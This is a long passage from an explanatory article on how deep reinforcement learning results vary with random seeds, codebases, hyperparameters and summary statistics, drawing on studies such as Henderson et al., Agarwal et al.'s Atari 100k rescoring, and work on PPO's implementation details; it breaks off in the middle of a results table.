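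The table gives average returns, with 95% intervals obtained by resampling the five runs. With so few runs, such intervals are themselves rough.

| Robot | DDPG | ACKTR | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,037 (3,664–6,574) | 3,888 (2,288–5,131) | 1,255 (999–1,464) | 3,043 (1,920–4,165) |
| Hopper | 1,632 (607–2,370) | 2,546 (1,875–3,217) | 2,965 (2,854–3,076) | 2,715 (2,589–2,847) |
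| Walker2d | 1,582 (901–2,174) | 2,285 (1,246–3,235) | 3,072 (2,957–3,183) | 2,926 (2,514–3,361) |
| Swimmer | 31 (21–46) | 50 (42–55) | 214 (141–287) | 107 (101–118) |

DDPG has the highest average on HalfCheetah and the lowest on the other three robots, while TRPO's ranking is the reverse. A paper that showed only HalfCheetah could present DDPG as the best of the four algorithms, though its lead over ACKTR there is not statistically significant (p = 0.10).

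Henderson and colleagues attribute DDPG's results to the way it explores. Its policy outputs a single action for each observation, so during training the algorithm adds random noise to try other actions. A bad action slows the robot on HalfCheetah, but on Hopper it can topple the robot and end the episode. Many exploratory attempts on Hopper therefore fail, and the network that estimates returns has trouble learning the value of a good hop. The algorithm then learns to stay upright instead of hopping. Hopper gives a bonus of 1 for each upright step, so a robot that stands still for the full 1,000 steps collects about 1,000 points. DDPG averaged 1,632, so at least some of its runs also moved forward.

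The explanation is plausible, but the study did not test it by switching off the rule about falls. Voelcker and colleagues later did that for other algorithms, and the effect varied among them.

In Swimmer, a rising score can mislead even when nobody has made a mistake. The robot earns reward for moving forward, but it can collect a return of about 130, more than PPO's average in the table, by curling up and flailing without swimming in any recognizable way. An algorithm that gets stuck there produces a learning curve that climbs and levels off, like that of a successful algorithm. Henderson and colleagues found the problem by watching videos of the trained policies, and they recommend that papers publish such videos alongside the returns.

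### Three codebases for one algorithm

The study also compared three published implementations of TRPO: the original code, rllab's, and the one in OpenAI Baselines, a collection of reference implementations. All three used a policy network with two hidden layers of 64 units. The figures are average returns with standard errors.

| Implementation of TRPO | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
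| rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

On HalfCheetah, the original code scored more than nine times as much as the Baselines code, but the Baselines code had the highest average on Hopper, so no implementation was best on both tasks. A researcher could have ended up with a weak baseline on HalfCheetah through the choice of library, whether deliberately or by accident.

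Programming differences explain only part of the gap. According to the paper's supplement, rllab's version estimated the value of states with a linear function, while the others used a neural network. For the learning curves that compare the three, the group also gave rllab and the original code larger batches of 20,000 steps, against a default of 5,000 in Baselines. A paper that reports only that it "compared with TRPO" leaves out such differences.

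The study also reports two different TRPO scores on HalfCheetah, 1,255 in its comparison of four algorithms and 205 in its comparison of codebases, although it describes both as coming from the Baselines code with default settings.

The shape of the network affected PPO most. With two layers of 64 units, PPO scored 2,790 on Hopper and 2,201 on HalfCheetah. With layers of 400 and 300 units, it scored 61 and −1,180. PPO is supposed to change the policy only a little at each update, but Henderson and colleagues found that the policy's action probabilities changed 33.5 times as much, on average, with the bigger network. They suggest that enlarging the network may also require adjusting the learning rate or PPO's limit on updates.

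The network that failed here has the same shape as the one Islam and colleagues had found best for TRPO and DDPG. Using that network for every algorithm would have made PPO fail, even though giving every algorithm the same network seems fair.

### Ten identical runs in two groups

The best-known experiment from these papers compares TRPO with itself. The researchers trained it ten times on HalfCheetah with identical hyperparameters and different seeds, then randomly split the runs into two groups of five and plotted each group's average. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. A t-test, averaged over training, gave t = −9.09 and p = 0.0016. Both papers report these values, so they describe a single experiment. The first paper also reports that the same procedure on Hopper showed no significant difference (p = 0.18).

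The p-value of 0.0016 makes the split look rarer than it could have been. Ten runs can be divided into two groups of five in only 126 ways, so a random draw produces any particular division, even the five best runs against the five worst, with a probability of 1 in 126, or 0.8%. The lower figure depends on the t-test's assumption that scores follow a bell curve. The result still matters in practice, because five runs was a normal number at the time and a reader who saw the two curves labeled as different algorithms would have believed there was a difference.

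In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) deliberately compared two algorithms that performed the same, without naming them. With five runs each on HalfCheetah, they got p = 0.031 and a confidence interval for the difference of 259 to 1,564 points. At the usual threshold of 0.05, one such comparison in 20 will produce a false difference on average, and the risk of at least one grows with the number of comparisons. A paper that tests a new method against three baselines on four robots makes 12 comparisons. If these were independent, the chance of at least one false difference would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%.

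Earlier papers had often used even fewer runs or reported only some of them. According to the survey by Henderson and colleagues, the PPO paper averaged three to nine runs, and the ACKTR paper reported only its best two or three. If scores follow a bell curve, the average of the best three out of ten runs is about one standard deviation above the algorithm's true average, so a baseline that reports all its runs is at a disadvantage.

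The number of runs needed to detect an improvement depends on the algorithm and the robot. Henderson and colleagues raised every score in each set of five by 25% and simulated many comparisons between the raised scores and the originals. The improvement was statistically significant in every simulated comparison for TRPO and PPO on Hopper, but in none for DDPG on HalfCheetah.

A standard formula gives the number of runs for each algorithm in a comparison:

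runs ≈ 2 × (2.8 × σ / Δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference the researcher wants to detect. The factor 2.8 corresponds to a significance threshold of 5% and an 80% chance of finding the difference. PPO's score on HalfCheetah, 2,201 with a standard error of 323 over five runs, implies a σ of about 720. Detecting a 25% improvement, or 550 points, would take about 27 runs of each algorithm, and detecting one half as large would take four times as many. *What Broke & Why* (2026) applies the same calculation to the reinforcement learning that companies use to refine language models. With a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points between runs, detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per method, and detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

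### What a fixed seed removes

Henderson and colleagues call hyperparameters and code extrinsic sources of variation, and random seeds and environment properties intrinsic ones. Researchers can remove extrinsic variation by publishing their code and settings and using each other's. They can technically remove the effect of the seeds too, but the result is harder to interpret.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured the effect of each source of randomness separately. They wrote an implementation of DQN that gave identical results every time on one machine, then trained it on the Atari game Breakout for 20 million steps, varying one source while holding the others fixed. Each group had five runs.

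| What varied between the five runs | Average final score | Standard deviation, as a share of the average |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% |
| Choice of stored experiences | 132.8 | 7% |
| Arithmetic on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12% |
| Exploratory actions | 126.9 | 17% |
| Sticky actions in the game | 29.0 | 38% |
| Initial network weights | 108.6 | 44% |

Rounding differences in the graphics processor's arithmetic, which most researchers would ignore, spread the scores by 12%. The ranking of the sources of variation is uncertain because five runs give a poor estimate of a standard deviation. Nagarajan and colleagues found a significant difference between the effects of the initial weights and the graphics processor only at a lenient threshold of 10%. The sticky-action group also played a harder version of the game, so its average score is not directly comparable with the others.

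The first row shows a lucky result. With the seed fixed, the score was 146.7 every time, but the average over five other sets of initial weights was 108.6.

When Nagarajan and colleagues ran the same deterministic code on a second machine, with a different graphics processor, operating system and library versions, the learning curves matched at the very beginning and then diverged.

### Checklists and reproduction challenges

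Joelle Pineau, one of Henderson's co-authors, later worked on the problem at the conference level. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) describes a programme that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, introduced in 2019. The programme covered all of machine learning and had three parts: a code-sharing policy, a compulsory checklist, and a challenge in which outsiders tried to reproduce accepted papers. The report uses "reproducible" for an experiment repeated with the same data and tools, which is closer to what Nagarajan and colleagues call "replicable".

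Under the code policy, accepted papers with new algorithms were expected, but not required, to come with code. The share of accepted papers with code rose from under 50% in 2018 to 74.4% in 2019. Reviewers recorded 5,298 cases in which a submission came with code, looked at the code in 2,255 of them and found it useful in 1,315.

Authors had to fill in the checklist when they submitted a paper and again for the final version. Its items included a clear description of the algorithm, a definition of the statistics and clearly defined error bars. For 97% of submissions, authors answered that they had clearly described the mathematical setting, algorithm or model. For 36%, they answered that error bars did not apply, although they listed theory as the main subject of only 9%. The answers were useful to 34% of reviewers.

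These answers are the authors' own, and reviewers' reports only partly confirmed the one answer that the organisers could compare with them. About 40% of authors stated at submission that they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers.

The challenge had begun at another conference, ICLR, in 2018, mainly as a project for students on graduate courses.

| Challenge | Papers that participants chose to reproduce | Institutions taking part | Reports reviewed |
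|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2018 | 123 | 31 | Not available |
| ICLR 2019 | 90 | 35 | 26 |
| NeurIPS 2019 | 173 | 73 | 84 |

In 2020 the organisers extended the challenge to seven leading conferences. They did not publish a success rate, because most reports found that only parts of a paper held up. Pineau and colleagues cite a separate 2019 study that tried to replicate 255 machine-learning papers and succeeded with 63.5%. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who expected their results to hold may have been more willing to help, so their help may not explain the whole gap.

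Pineau and colleagues report no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the quality of papers. Papers with code got higher scores from reviewers, but this may be because careful authors are more likely to share code. Published code also doesn't guarantee a correct result, since rerunning it repeats any mistakes it contains. Reimplementing the algorithm from its description can expose those mistakes, but sharing code makes this step easier to skip.

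### What papers still leave out

Audits of published papers show more directly how reinforcement learning results are reported. For *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (2022), Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues read 75 papers from 2016 to 2022 on cooperative multi-agent learning, in which several agents learn to work together for a shared reward. They recorded what each paper reported.

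| Detail | Share of the 75 papers that give it |
|---|---|
| Length of training | 87% |
| Number of independent runs | 71% |
| Spread of scores between runs | 65% |
| Public code | 48% |
| Number of test episodes at each evaluation | 35% |
| How often evaluation took place | 27% |
| A statistical test | 1% (one paper) |

The missing details affect comparisons. The most popular algorithm in the collection was QMIX, and the most popular benchmark was SMAC, in which a team of units fights battles in the video game StarCraft II. Papers reported very different win rates for QMIX on the same SMAC map. Gorsane and colleagues traced part of the difference to the version of the environment and the length of training. Win rates still differed among papers that matched on both of these and on every other detail they disclosed.

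The choice of maps could also change a conclusion, as the choice of games did in Atari. Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed data published by SMAC's developers, with five runs per algorithm on 14 maps. QMIX beat VDN, an older algorithm, across all 14 maps. On six of them, two from each difficulty level, the two algorithms performed equally well and VDN learned faster. Six maps was a normal number for a paper, and researchers could choose them after seeing the results.

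*How much can change in a year?* (Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up that added 29 papers from April to December 2022, found little progress. The share of papers that did not state how they combined scores from different runs fell from 28% to 20%, a difference of only two or three papers in a sample of that size. Reporting of the spread between runs had not meaningfully changed. QMIX's scores still varied widely between papers, except on easy maps that newer algorithms all solve. SMAC's developers had meanwhile discovered that agents could win by memorising what to do at each time step, the same weakness that the Brute had exposed in Atari, and had released a second version with more randomness.

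Computing costs help explain why researchers are slow to change their habits. Patterson and colleagues observe that computing has become cheaper, but the tasks in typical experiments have grown just as quickly, so researchers still cannot afford many runs. Gorsane and colleagues found that studies on an earlier, cheaper StarCraft benchmark used 10 to 20 runs, while studies on SMAC tend to use about five.

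Years after the comparison of three TRPO codebases, researchers still treat different implementations as the same algorithm, and cost does not explain why. *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations* (2025) identified 23 published papers that did so, ten of them from NeurIPS. The search covered only papers that cited at least two of the popular libraries, so the count does not show how common the practice is across the field. Some of the 23 used one library's PPO or SAC for part of their experiments and another library's for the rest.

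## Rescoring a small-data Atari benchmark with a hundred runs

Henderson and colleagues trained each algorithm five times per robot, enough to show that scores vary widely but not to tell which small gains were real. Atari 100k, a version of the Atari benchmark with much shorter training, made a larger test practical. Each algorithm gets 100,000 decisions per game, or just under two hours of play, compared with about 38 days in the usual benchmark.

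Between 2019 and 2021, researchers reported a series of new best results on this benchmark. One group then trained each of the leading algorithms 100 times on every game, and several of the reported gains disappeared.

### SimPLe against Rainbow

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark together with an algorithm for it, SimPLe (simulated policy learning). SimPLe trains a network to predict the next screen and reward, then trains PPO inside the predicted game. PPO makes 15.2 million decisions there, compared with about 100,000 in the real game.

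Kaiser and colleagues listed scores for 36 games but compared algorithms on only the 26 in which SimPLe or Rainbow did better than random play within 100,000 decisions. The choice therefore depended on what two algorithms could do in 2019, and a later algorithm that learns one of the other ten does not score higher for it.

SimPLe scored higher than Rainbow in most of the games. In more than half of them, Rainbow needed at least twice as much play to catch up, and in Freeway more than ten times as much. Kaiser and colleagues described their Rainbow baseline as highly tuned, but they tuned it on one game, Pong, with 1 million decisions per run, and then used the best settings at 100,000. With these settings, Rainbow makes 20,000 decisions before it starts to learn, and then updates its network once every four decisions. In a run of 100,000 decisions, it therefore learns nothing for the first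 fifth of the run and makes only 20,000 updates.

van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019), in *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, retuned Rainbow for short training. The first two had helped to develop Rainbow. They doubted that SimPLe's predicted game could add much, because Rainbow already stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. A model that predicts one step ahead from a state the agent has visited can at best return the step that is already in storage.

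This version of Rainbow became known as data-efficient Rainbow (DER). It starts learning after 1,600 decisions and then updates after every decision, for about 98,000 updates in total. It adds up the actual rewards of 20 steps, instead of 3, before estimating the rest, and it uses a smaller network and a higher learning rate. With five runs per game, DER matched SimPLe's median score after 70,000 decisions, finished about 25% ahead, and scored higher in 17 of the 26 games.

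Those 17 wins were against the scores in the first version of the SimPLe paper. Kaiser and colleagues had since improved SimPLe by training its prediction network five times longer, and with the new scores DER and SimPLe win 13 games each. The revision also shows how unstable five-run averages are. Longer training raised most scores, but SimPLe's average fell from 4,540 to 2,205 in Krull and from 323 to 51 in Kangaroo. The standard deviation between runs had been more than half the average in Krull and larger than the average in Kangaroo, so chance may explain much of both drops.

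Kielak (2020), in *Importance of using appropriate baselines for evaluation of data-efficiency*, argued that SimPLe's advantage came from extra training on each piece of data and that the predicted game had little to do with it. He tested this with OTRainbow ("overtrained Rainbow"), which makes eight updates per decision, 32 times the usual rate. OTRainbow beat Kaiser and colleagues' Rainbow baseline in all 26 games and split the games with SimPLe 13 to 13. Each run took less than a day, compared with more than three weeks for SimPLe.

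### Small gains in the median

Researchers compared algorithms on Atari 100k by their median human-normalised score over the 26 games. The table gives the medians listed in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations* (Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues, 2020).

| Algorithm | Main idea | Runs per game | Published median |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | Practise in a predicted game | 5 | 0.144 |
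| DER | Rainbow tuned for short training | 5 | 0.161 |
| OTRainbow | Rainbow with eight updates per decision | 5 | 0.204 |
| CURL | Also learn to match altered copies of the same screen | 20 | 0.175 |
| DrQ | Shift the screen images slightly at random | 5 | 0.268 |
| SPR | Also learn to predict the network's own future internal state | 10 | 0.415 |

*CURL* (2020) reports a median score of 17.5%, 1.4 percentage points above DER's 16.1%. The ranking differs by mean score, with SimPLe first at 44.3%, followed by CURL at 38.1% and DER at 28.5%.

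SPR's gain over DrQ was much larger, but only part of it came from SPR's main idea, predicting future states. Schwarzer and colleagues also made two updates per decision and changed other settings. When they switched off the prediction and kept everything else, the median was 0.346. By these figures, about half of the improvement from 0.268 to 0.415 came from the better baseline.

Medians from different papers may also use different human reference scores. Kielak took his from the DQN paper, where the human score in Boxing is 4.3, while van Hasselt and colleagues used a later set, where it is 12.1. SimPLe's revised Boxing score of 7.8 is 188% of human performance by the first reference and 64% by the second.

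### 18,200 training runs

Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, studied how much these medians depend on luck. Two of them, Max Schwarzer and Aaron Courville, had worked on SPR. They trained DER, OTRainbow, CURL, DrQ and SPR 100 times on each of the 26 games. They did the same with a second version of DrQ, which replaced the original code's 5% share of random actions during testing with the usual, much smaller share. Including an extra 100 runs of DER per game, the project took 18,200 training runs and 2,400 to 3,600 days of GPU time.

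The group then simulated studies with fewer runs by drawing five of the 100 runs at random for each game, calculating the median, and repeating this 100,000 times. The medians varied so much that a five-run study could easily have ranked the algorithms in a different order. Several published medians were far from the average of the simulated ones.

| Published claim | Finding with 100 runs per game |
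|---|---|
| OTRainbow beats DER | DER may well be the better of the two |
| CURL beats DER | DER is better |
| SPR beats DrQ | SPR is better, by about 0.08 instead of 0.147 when DrQ uses the usual test settings |

CURL's lead came from how its developers scored it. They evaluated the agent ten times during training and reported the highest result, but compared it with DER's score at the end of training. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, its score was far above CURL's published result. Four years earlier, Machado and colleagues had warned against reporting the best point in training.

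Agarwal and colleagues wrote their own version of DER because no public code existed. It looks 10 steps ahead instead of the original's 20, which probably matters little, since van Hasselt and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two settings.

Besides being noisy, the median is biased when there are few runs. Suppose an algorithm always scores 0.1 in the first of three games and 0.3 in the second. In the third, it scores 0 in half of its runs and 1 in the other half, so its true average is 0.5. The true median of the three averages is 0.3. With one run per game, the median is 0.3 if the algorithm scores 1 in the third game and 0.1 if it scores 0, which averages 0.2. More runs remove the error, because the third game's average then settles near 0.5. In other suites the error can go the other way. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100 runs,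 more than a third of its real lead over DrQ.

Fixing the random seeds would not have helped. When Agarwal and colleagues ran DER twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were almost unrelated, because arithmetic on the graphics processor still varied between runs.

### Tools for a handful of runs

Few groups can do 100 runs, so Agarwal and colleagues proposed ways to draw more reliable conclusions from three to ten, and released them in a software library called rliable.

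The first is a confidence interval for the whole suite, calculated by the stratified bootstrap. With five runs on each of 26 games, it works as follows:

1. For each game, draw five scores at random from the five available, putting each back after drawing it. Some runs will appear twice and others not at all.
2. Calculate the summary score, such as the median, from the resulting 130 scores.
3. Repeat the first two steps 50,000 times.
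4. Sort the 50,000 results and cut off the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. What remains is the 95% interval.

"Stratified" means that runs are drawn separately within each game, so every game keeps its weight. Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on 200 runs of DER, which gave them a good estimate of its true score. The intervals contained that score about as often as they should with ten runs per game, but were too narrow with three. A bootstrap for one game is much less reliable because it draws from only five scores, and for many games even 30 runs were not enough.

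The interval shows how much the result might change if someone retrained the algorithm on the same 26 games. It gives no information about other games. In the 200-million-frame version of the benchmark, the intervals were much wider when Agarwal and colleagues also drew the games at random.

The next tools replace the mean and median. Suppose an algorithm has one run on each of eight games, with human-normalised scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.9, 1.0 and 6.0. The mean is 9.4 / 8 = 1.175, which is above the human level of 1 even though the algorithm beats the human score in only one game. The median, halfway between the fourth and fifth scores, is 0.45.

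The interquartile mean (IQM) drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest. Here that leaves 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, which average 0.525. The optimality gap is the average amount by which scores fall short of 1, counting scores above 1 as zero shortfall. Lower is better, and here the gap is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.1) / 8 = 0.45.

| Summary | Original scores | If 6.0 becomes 12.0 | If 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all become 0 |
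|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.175 | 1.925 | 1.1 |
| Median | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Interquartile mean | 0.525 | 0.525 | 0.45 |
| Optimality gap | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.525 |

Doubling one very high score raises the mean by 64% but doesn't change the other measures. Total failure in three of the eight games worsens the IQM and the optimality gap but not the median. With several runs per game, the IQM pools all the runs and averages the middle half of the scores. It varies less from one set of runs to the next than the median, which depends on the averages of only one or two games. For SPR, going from three runs to 100 changed the expected median by 0.05 and the expected IQM by 0.006.

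A performance profile is a curve that gives, for every threshold, the share of runs that score above it. Of the eight scores, 75% are above 0.25, 37.5% are above 0.75 and 12.5% are above 1.5. If one algorithm's curve is higher everywhere, it is better by any of these summaries. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on which part of the range matters. On the 200-million-frame benchmark, IQN's curve is higher than Rainbow's at thresholds above twice the human score and lower at thresholds below it.

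The probability of improvement is the probability that algorithm X beats algorithm Y on a randomly chosen game. For each game, it compares every run of X with every run of Y and takes the share of pairs that X wins, counting a tie as half a win. If X scores 0.5, 0.9 and 1.0 and Y scores 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, X wins 7 of the 9 pairs, or 78%. Averaging these shares over all games gives the probability of improvement. The measure ignores the size of each win, so an algorithm that is 1% better everywhere can look the same as one that is twice as good.

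Agarwal and colleagues applied the tools to results on other benchmarks. On Procgen, a set of 16 games with randomly generated levels, UCB-DrAC had only a 40 to 50% chance of beating PLR, a method it was supposed to improve on. On six tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, most algorithms did not consistently rank above the ones their developers said they had beaten.

### The smallest gain that a study can detect

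The formula for the number of runs that a comparison needs can be turned round to give the smallest difference that a given number of runs will reliably detect:

smallest detectable difference ≈ 4 × σ / √(runs per algorithm)

The smallest difference that five runs can reliably detect is about 1.8σ, where σ is the standard deviation between runs. With 20 runs it falls to 0.9σ, and with 100 runs to 0.4σ. For PPO on HalfCheetah, σ was about 720 points, so five runs can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1,300 points, more than half of PPO's average score.

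The formula assumes that scores follow a bell curve, but Atari scores rarely do. Agarwal and colleagues plotted 100 runs of DER for each game and found that most distributions were lopsided, had a long tail of very high scores, or had more than one peak. Freeway shows how two peaks can arise. The player guides a chicken across a busy road and earns a point only when it reaches the other side, which random play almost never achieves. In Kaiser and colleagues' experiments, SimPLe discovered this reward and learned the game in some runs but never found it in others.

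Averaging over many games reduces noise, because luck in one game partly cancels luck in another. If the noise were equal and independent in all 26 games, their mean would have about a fifth (1/√26) of the noise of a single game. Five runs per game could then detect an average gain of about 0.35σ.

The median needs more runs than the IQM to show the same improvement. Agarwal and colleagues took SPR's scores, raised them by a fixed percentage, and checked how many runs it took for the median to show the gain. Detecting a 25% gain took 25 runs per game, and detecting a 10% gain took 100. CURL's published lead over DER was about 9% of DER's median and came from 20 runs of CURL and five of DER. That experiment could not have shown which algorithm was better, even if both had been scored the same way.

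A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't show that two algorithms are equal. SPR's lead over DER was not significant with 5 to 15 runs per game, but it was with more runs. This is one reason Agarwal and colleagues prefer intervals to significance tests. With five runs, the interval for SPR's lead over DrQ went from −0.09 to 0.18, so SPR might be slightly worse or a good deal better.

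Colas and colleagues calculated how many runs a comparison on a single task needs, and others have asked for far more, up to 10,000 per task. Most researchers don't have the computing time for that. On Atari 100k, the small-data version of the benchmark, one run took three to five hours, so 100 runs of one algorithm on every game take 325 to 540 days on one processor. Five runs take 16 to 27 days. Patterson and colleagues suggest, as a compromise, that researchers calculate the interval first and then decide whether they need more runs. They also warn against dropping runs that went badly. Animal researchers sometimes exclude rats that perform poorly because certain genes are known to cause poor performance, but reinforcement learning researchers have no comparable reason to discard a failed run.

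### Tuning as a hidden advantage

Rainbow, the baseline in the first comparison with SimPLe, had the wrong settings and would have scored low every time, so more runs would not have corrected the result.

Patterson and colleagues recommend a procedure with two stages. Researchers first try a range of settings for each algorithm, with several runs per setting, and then train again with the best setting to measure its score. If the best value lies at the edge of the range, they should widen the range and search again. Kaiser and colleagues' search for Rainbow would have failed this check. For the three settings that matter most here, the best value was the largest they tried: 3 steps of look-ahead from a choice of 1 and 3, 20,000 decisions before learning, and four decisions between updates. van Hasselt and colleagues later increased look-ahead to 20 steps and used smaller values for the other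 two settings. Widening the range might have found the better look-ahead, but the other two needed a search at the right training length, because small values had already scored worse at 1 million decisions.

The second stage matters because the best score among several settings is partly due to luck. For SUNRISE, an algorithm that combines several networks, the reported score on each game was the best of eight settings, with three runs of each. Even if the settings made no difference, the best of eight three-run averages would be about 0.8σ above the true score, assuming scores follow a bell curve. Agarwal and colleagues simulated this selection by giving DER a setting that did nothing, and found that the selection explained much of SUNRISE's lead over DER.

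The best hyperparameter settings can also change with training length. Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues (2024), in *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied which settings stay good across training regimes and proposed a score for this consistency. Researchers usually inherit settings from earlier papers, so a setting that doesn't carry over may handicap an algorithm unnoticed. Castro, a co-author, reports that both the settings and the experiment length could change how algorithms ranked.

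Training length can affect how algorithms compare. SimPLe beat an untuned PPO at 100,000 decisions, but PPO had caught up by 500,000, so the claim that SimPLe is more efficient holds only for the shorter budget.

An algorithm that scores well with its best settings may need more tuning to find them. *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes two metrics for how strongly performance depends on tuning, and applies them to several ways of rescaling an algorithm's estimates of how good its actions were. The rescaling raised scores but also made the algorithms more sensitive to their settings. Two groups with different tuning budgets may therefore disagree about whether an algorithm beats its baseline.

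### What a summary score hides

Any summary of 26 games loses information about the individual games, including the IQM and performance profiles. The IQM ignores the bottom quarter of runs, which usually come from the hardest games, so an algorithm could improve on those games without changing its IQM. A performance profile pools runs from all games, so two algorithms with the same curve may be good at different games. Agarwal and colleagues accept that no single number is enough. They suggest also reporting the average of the bottom quarter of runs, and they publish every individual run so that others can calculate other statistics.

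With five runs, the single-game scores are the least reliable figures in the paper, so a reader who looks for patterns in a table of all 26 games will find some that are only noise. The table is more useful for finding large differences worth a separate experiment, while the summary scores are better suited to judging which algorithm is better overall.

Some differences are large enough to see anyway. *NASDAQ* (2026), which introduces an algorithm of that name, lists mean scores of 0.65 for SPR, 0.93 for NASDAQ and 1.25 for DreamerV3, which trains in a learned model of the game, as SimPLe did. In Battle Zone, DreamerV3 scores 20,300 against 4,880 for NASDAQ, but it scores 0 in Freeway, where SPR scores 21. A researcher whose problem has rare rewards, as Freeway does, might reasonably choose SPR despite its lower average.

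### Atari 100k in 2026

The benchmark is still in use, and many of the papers that report results on it have adopted the tools from 2021. *From Observations to Events* (2026) reports the IQM, the optimality gap, bootstrap intervals, performance profiles and the probability of improvement. *Identifiable Token Correspondence for World Models* (2026) reports a new best IQM and optimality gap.

The number of runs has not changed much. *NASDAQ* uses five per game, as does *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026). The 2026 paper compares variants of BBF, a 2023 agent that beat the human reference after two hours of play. In Alien, the paper's new variant averages 1,204.5 points and standard BBF averages 1,092.4, with standard deviations between runs of 221 and 93. The gap of 112 points is about one standard error and could easily be chance.

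Researchers still copy scores from other papers. *NASDAQ* takes DreamerV3's results from the original paper and can't give intervals for them, as it does for the other algorithms. Copied scores may also come from a different set-up. *JEDI* (2026) follows what it calls the standard protocol, in which the agent sees colour images of 64 by 64 pixels, but DER and SPR used grey images of 84 by 84. *Mixture-of-World Models* (2026) reports a human-normalised score of 110.4% from a single model for all 26 games, whereas most methods train a separate agent for each game.

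An agent can have a mean score above 1 and still play some games far below the human reference. In Alien, the new BBF variant's 1,204.5 points are about 15% of the way from random play to the human reference, and its score in Amidar is about 16% of the way. Its high scores in other games raise its mean.

The computing time needed to run the benchmark properly now depends heavily on the algorithm. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) retrained several agents on one graphics processor. DreamerV3 took 4 to 4.5 hours per game, while DIAMOND, which generates its practice screens with an image-generation model, took 145 to 150 hours. Five runs of DIAMOND on all 26 games would take more than two years on that processor, and 100 runs would take more than 40 years. The study trained each agent once per game and reported the spread over 20 test episodes, which shows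 how much one trained agent's score varies between episodes but not how much scores vary between training runs.

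## Five versions of PPO on 56 games

Running a program a hundred times shows how well it scores, but not whether the score is due to the algorithm it is named after. Two programs called PPO can differ in dozens of details that the published description leaves out. PPO is a well-documented case because its central idea fits in one formula and several groups have measured the effect of the rest of the code.

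### One formula and nine additions

In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), Schulman, Wolski and colleagues wanted to update the policy several times on each batch of experience. If the policy changes too much during these updates, the batch no longer reflects what the new policy would do, and further updates can ruin the policy.

For each action in the batch, PPO uses two numbers. The ratio r is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that collected the data. The advantage A estimates how much better the action turned out than the agent's average play from that state. PPO adjusts the policy to maximise the average over the batch of

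min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

Here "clip" forces r into the range between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and ε is typically 0.2.

If an action had a probability of 0.25 and an advantage of +2, and the new policy raises the probability to 0.35, r is 1.4. The first term is 2.8 and the second is 1.2 × 2 = 2.4, so the minimum is 2.4. The minimum is also 2.4 at a probability of 0.30, so raising the probability beyond that doesn't increase the objective. If the advantage is −2 and r is again 1.4, the terms are −2.8 and −2.4. The minimum is −2.8, so bringing the probability back down still increases the objective.

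Schulman and colleagues tested PPO on seven simulated robots, with three runs each. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with ε = 0.2 and −0.39 without any limit on the updates.

The formula doesn't specify how to estimate the advantage, how to scale the inputs or how to set the network's first weights. OpenAI's own program, published in its Baselines collection, had to settle all of this. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, found nine additions there that the PPO paper barely describes or leaves out:

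- The code clips the value network's estimates, so that they stay close to the previous ones. (The value network predicts the return still to come, and PPO needs it to calculate the advantage.)
- It divides rewards by a running measure of how widely the discounted return varies.
- It clips the rewards to a fixed range, such as −10 to 10.
- It rescales observations by their running average and spread.
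- It clips the rescaled observations too.
- It starts both networks from a special set of weights, called orthogonal, with a different scale for each layer.
- It uses the hyperbolic tangent function between layers.
- On some tasks, it lowers the learning rate as training goes on.
- It limits the overall size of each update to the weights.

Other codebases made different choices, and *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (Rao, Aljalbout and colleagues, 2020) compared several of them, including Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching code.

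| Technique | OpenAI Baselines | Spinning Up | rllab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale the advantages in each batch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rescale observations | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lower the learning rate over time | Yes | No | No |
| Limit the size of each update | Yes | No | No |
| Stop learning from a batch once the policy has changed too much | No | Yes | No |

### How much of PPO's lead came from the additions

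PPO's developers reported that it beat TRPO, an older method with the same purpose. But of the two programs, only PPO's had the nine additions. Engstrom and colleagues therefore built PPO without the additions, TRPO with them, and a version of PPO that kept additions but dropped the clipping of r. They trained at least 80 agents for each average return in the table.

| Version | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
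|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with additions (the standard program) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
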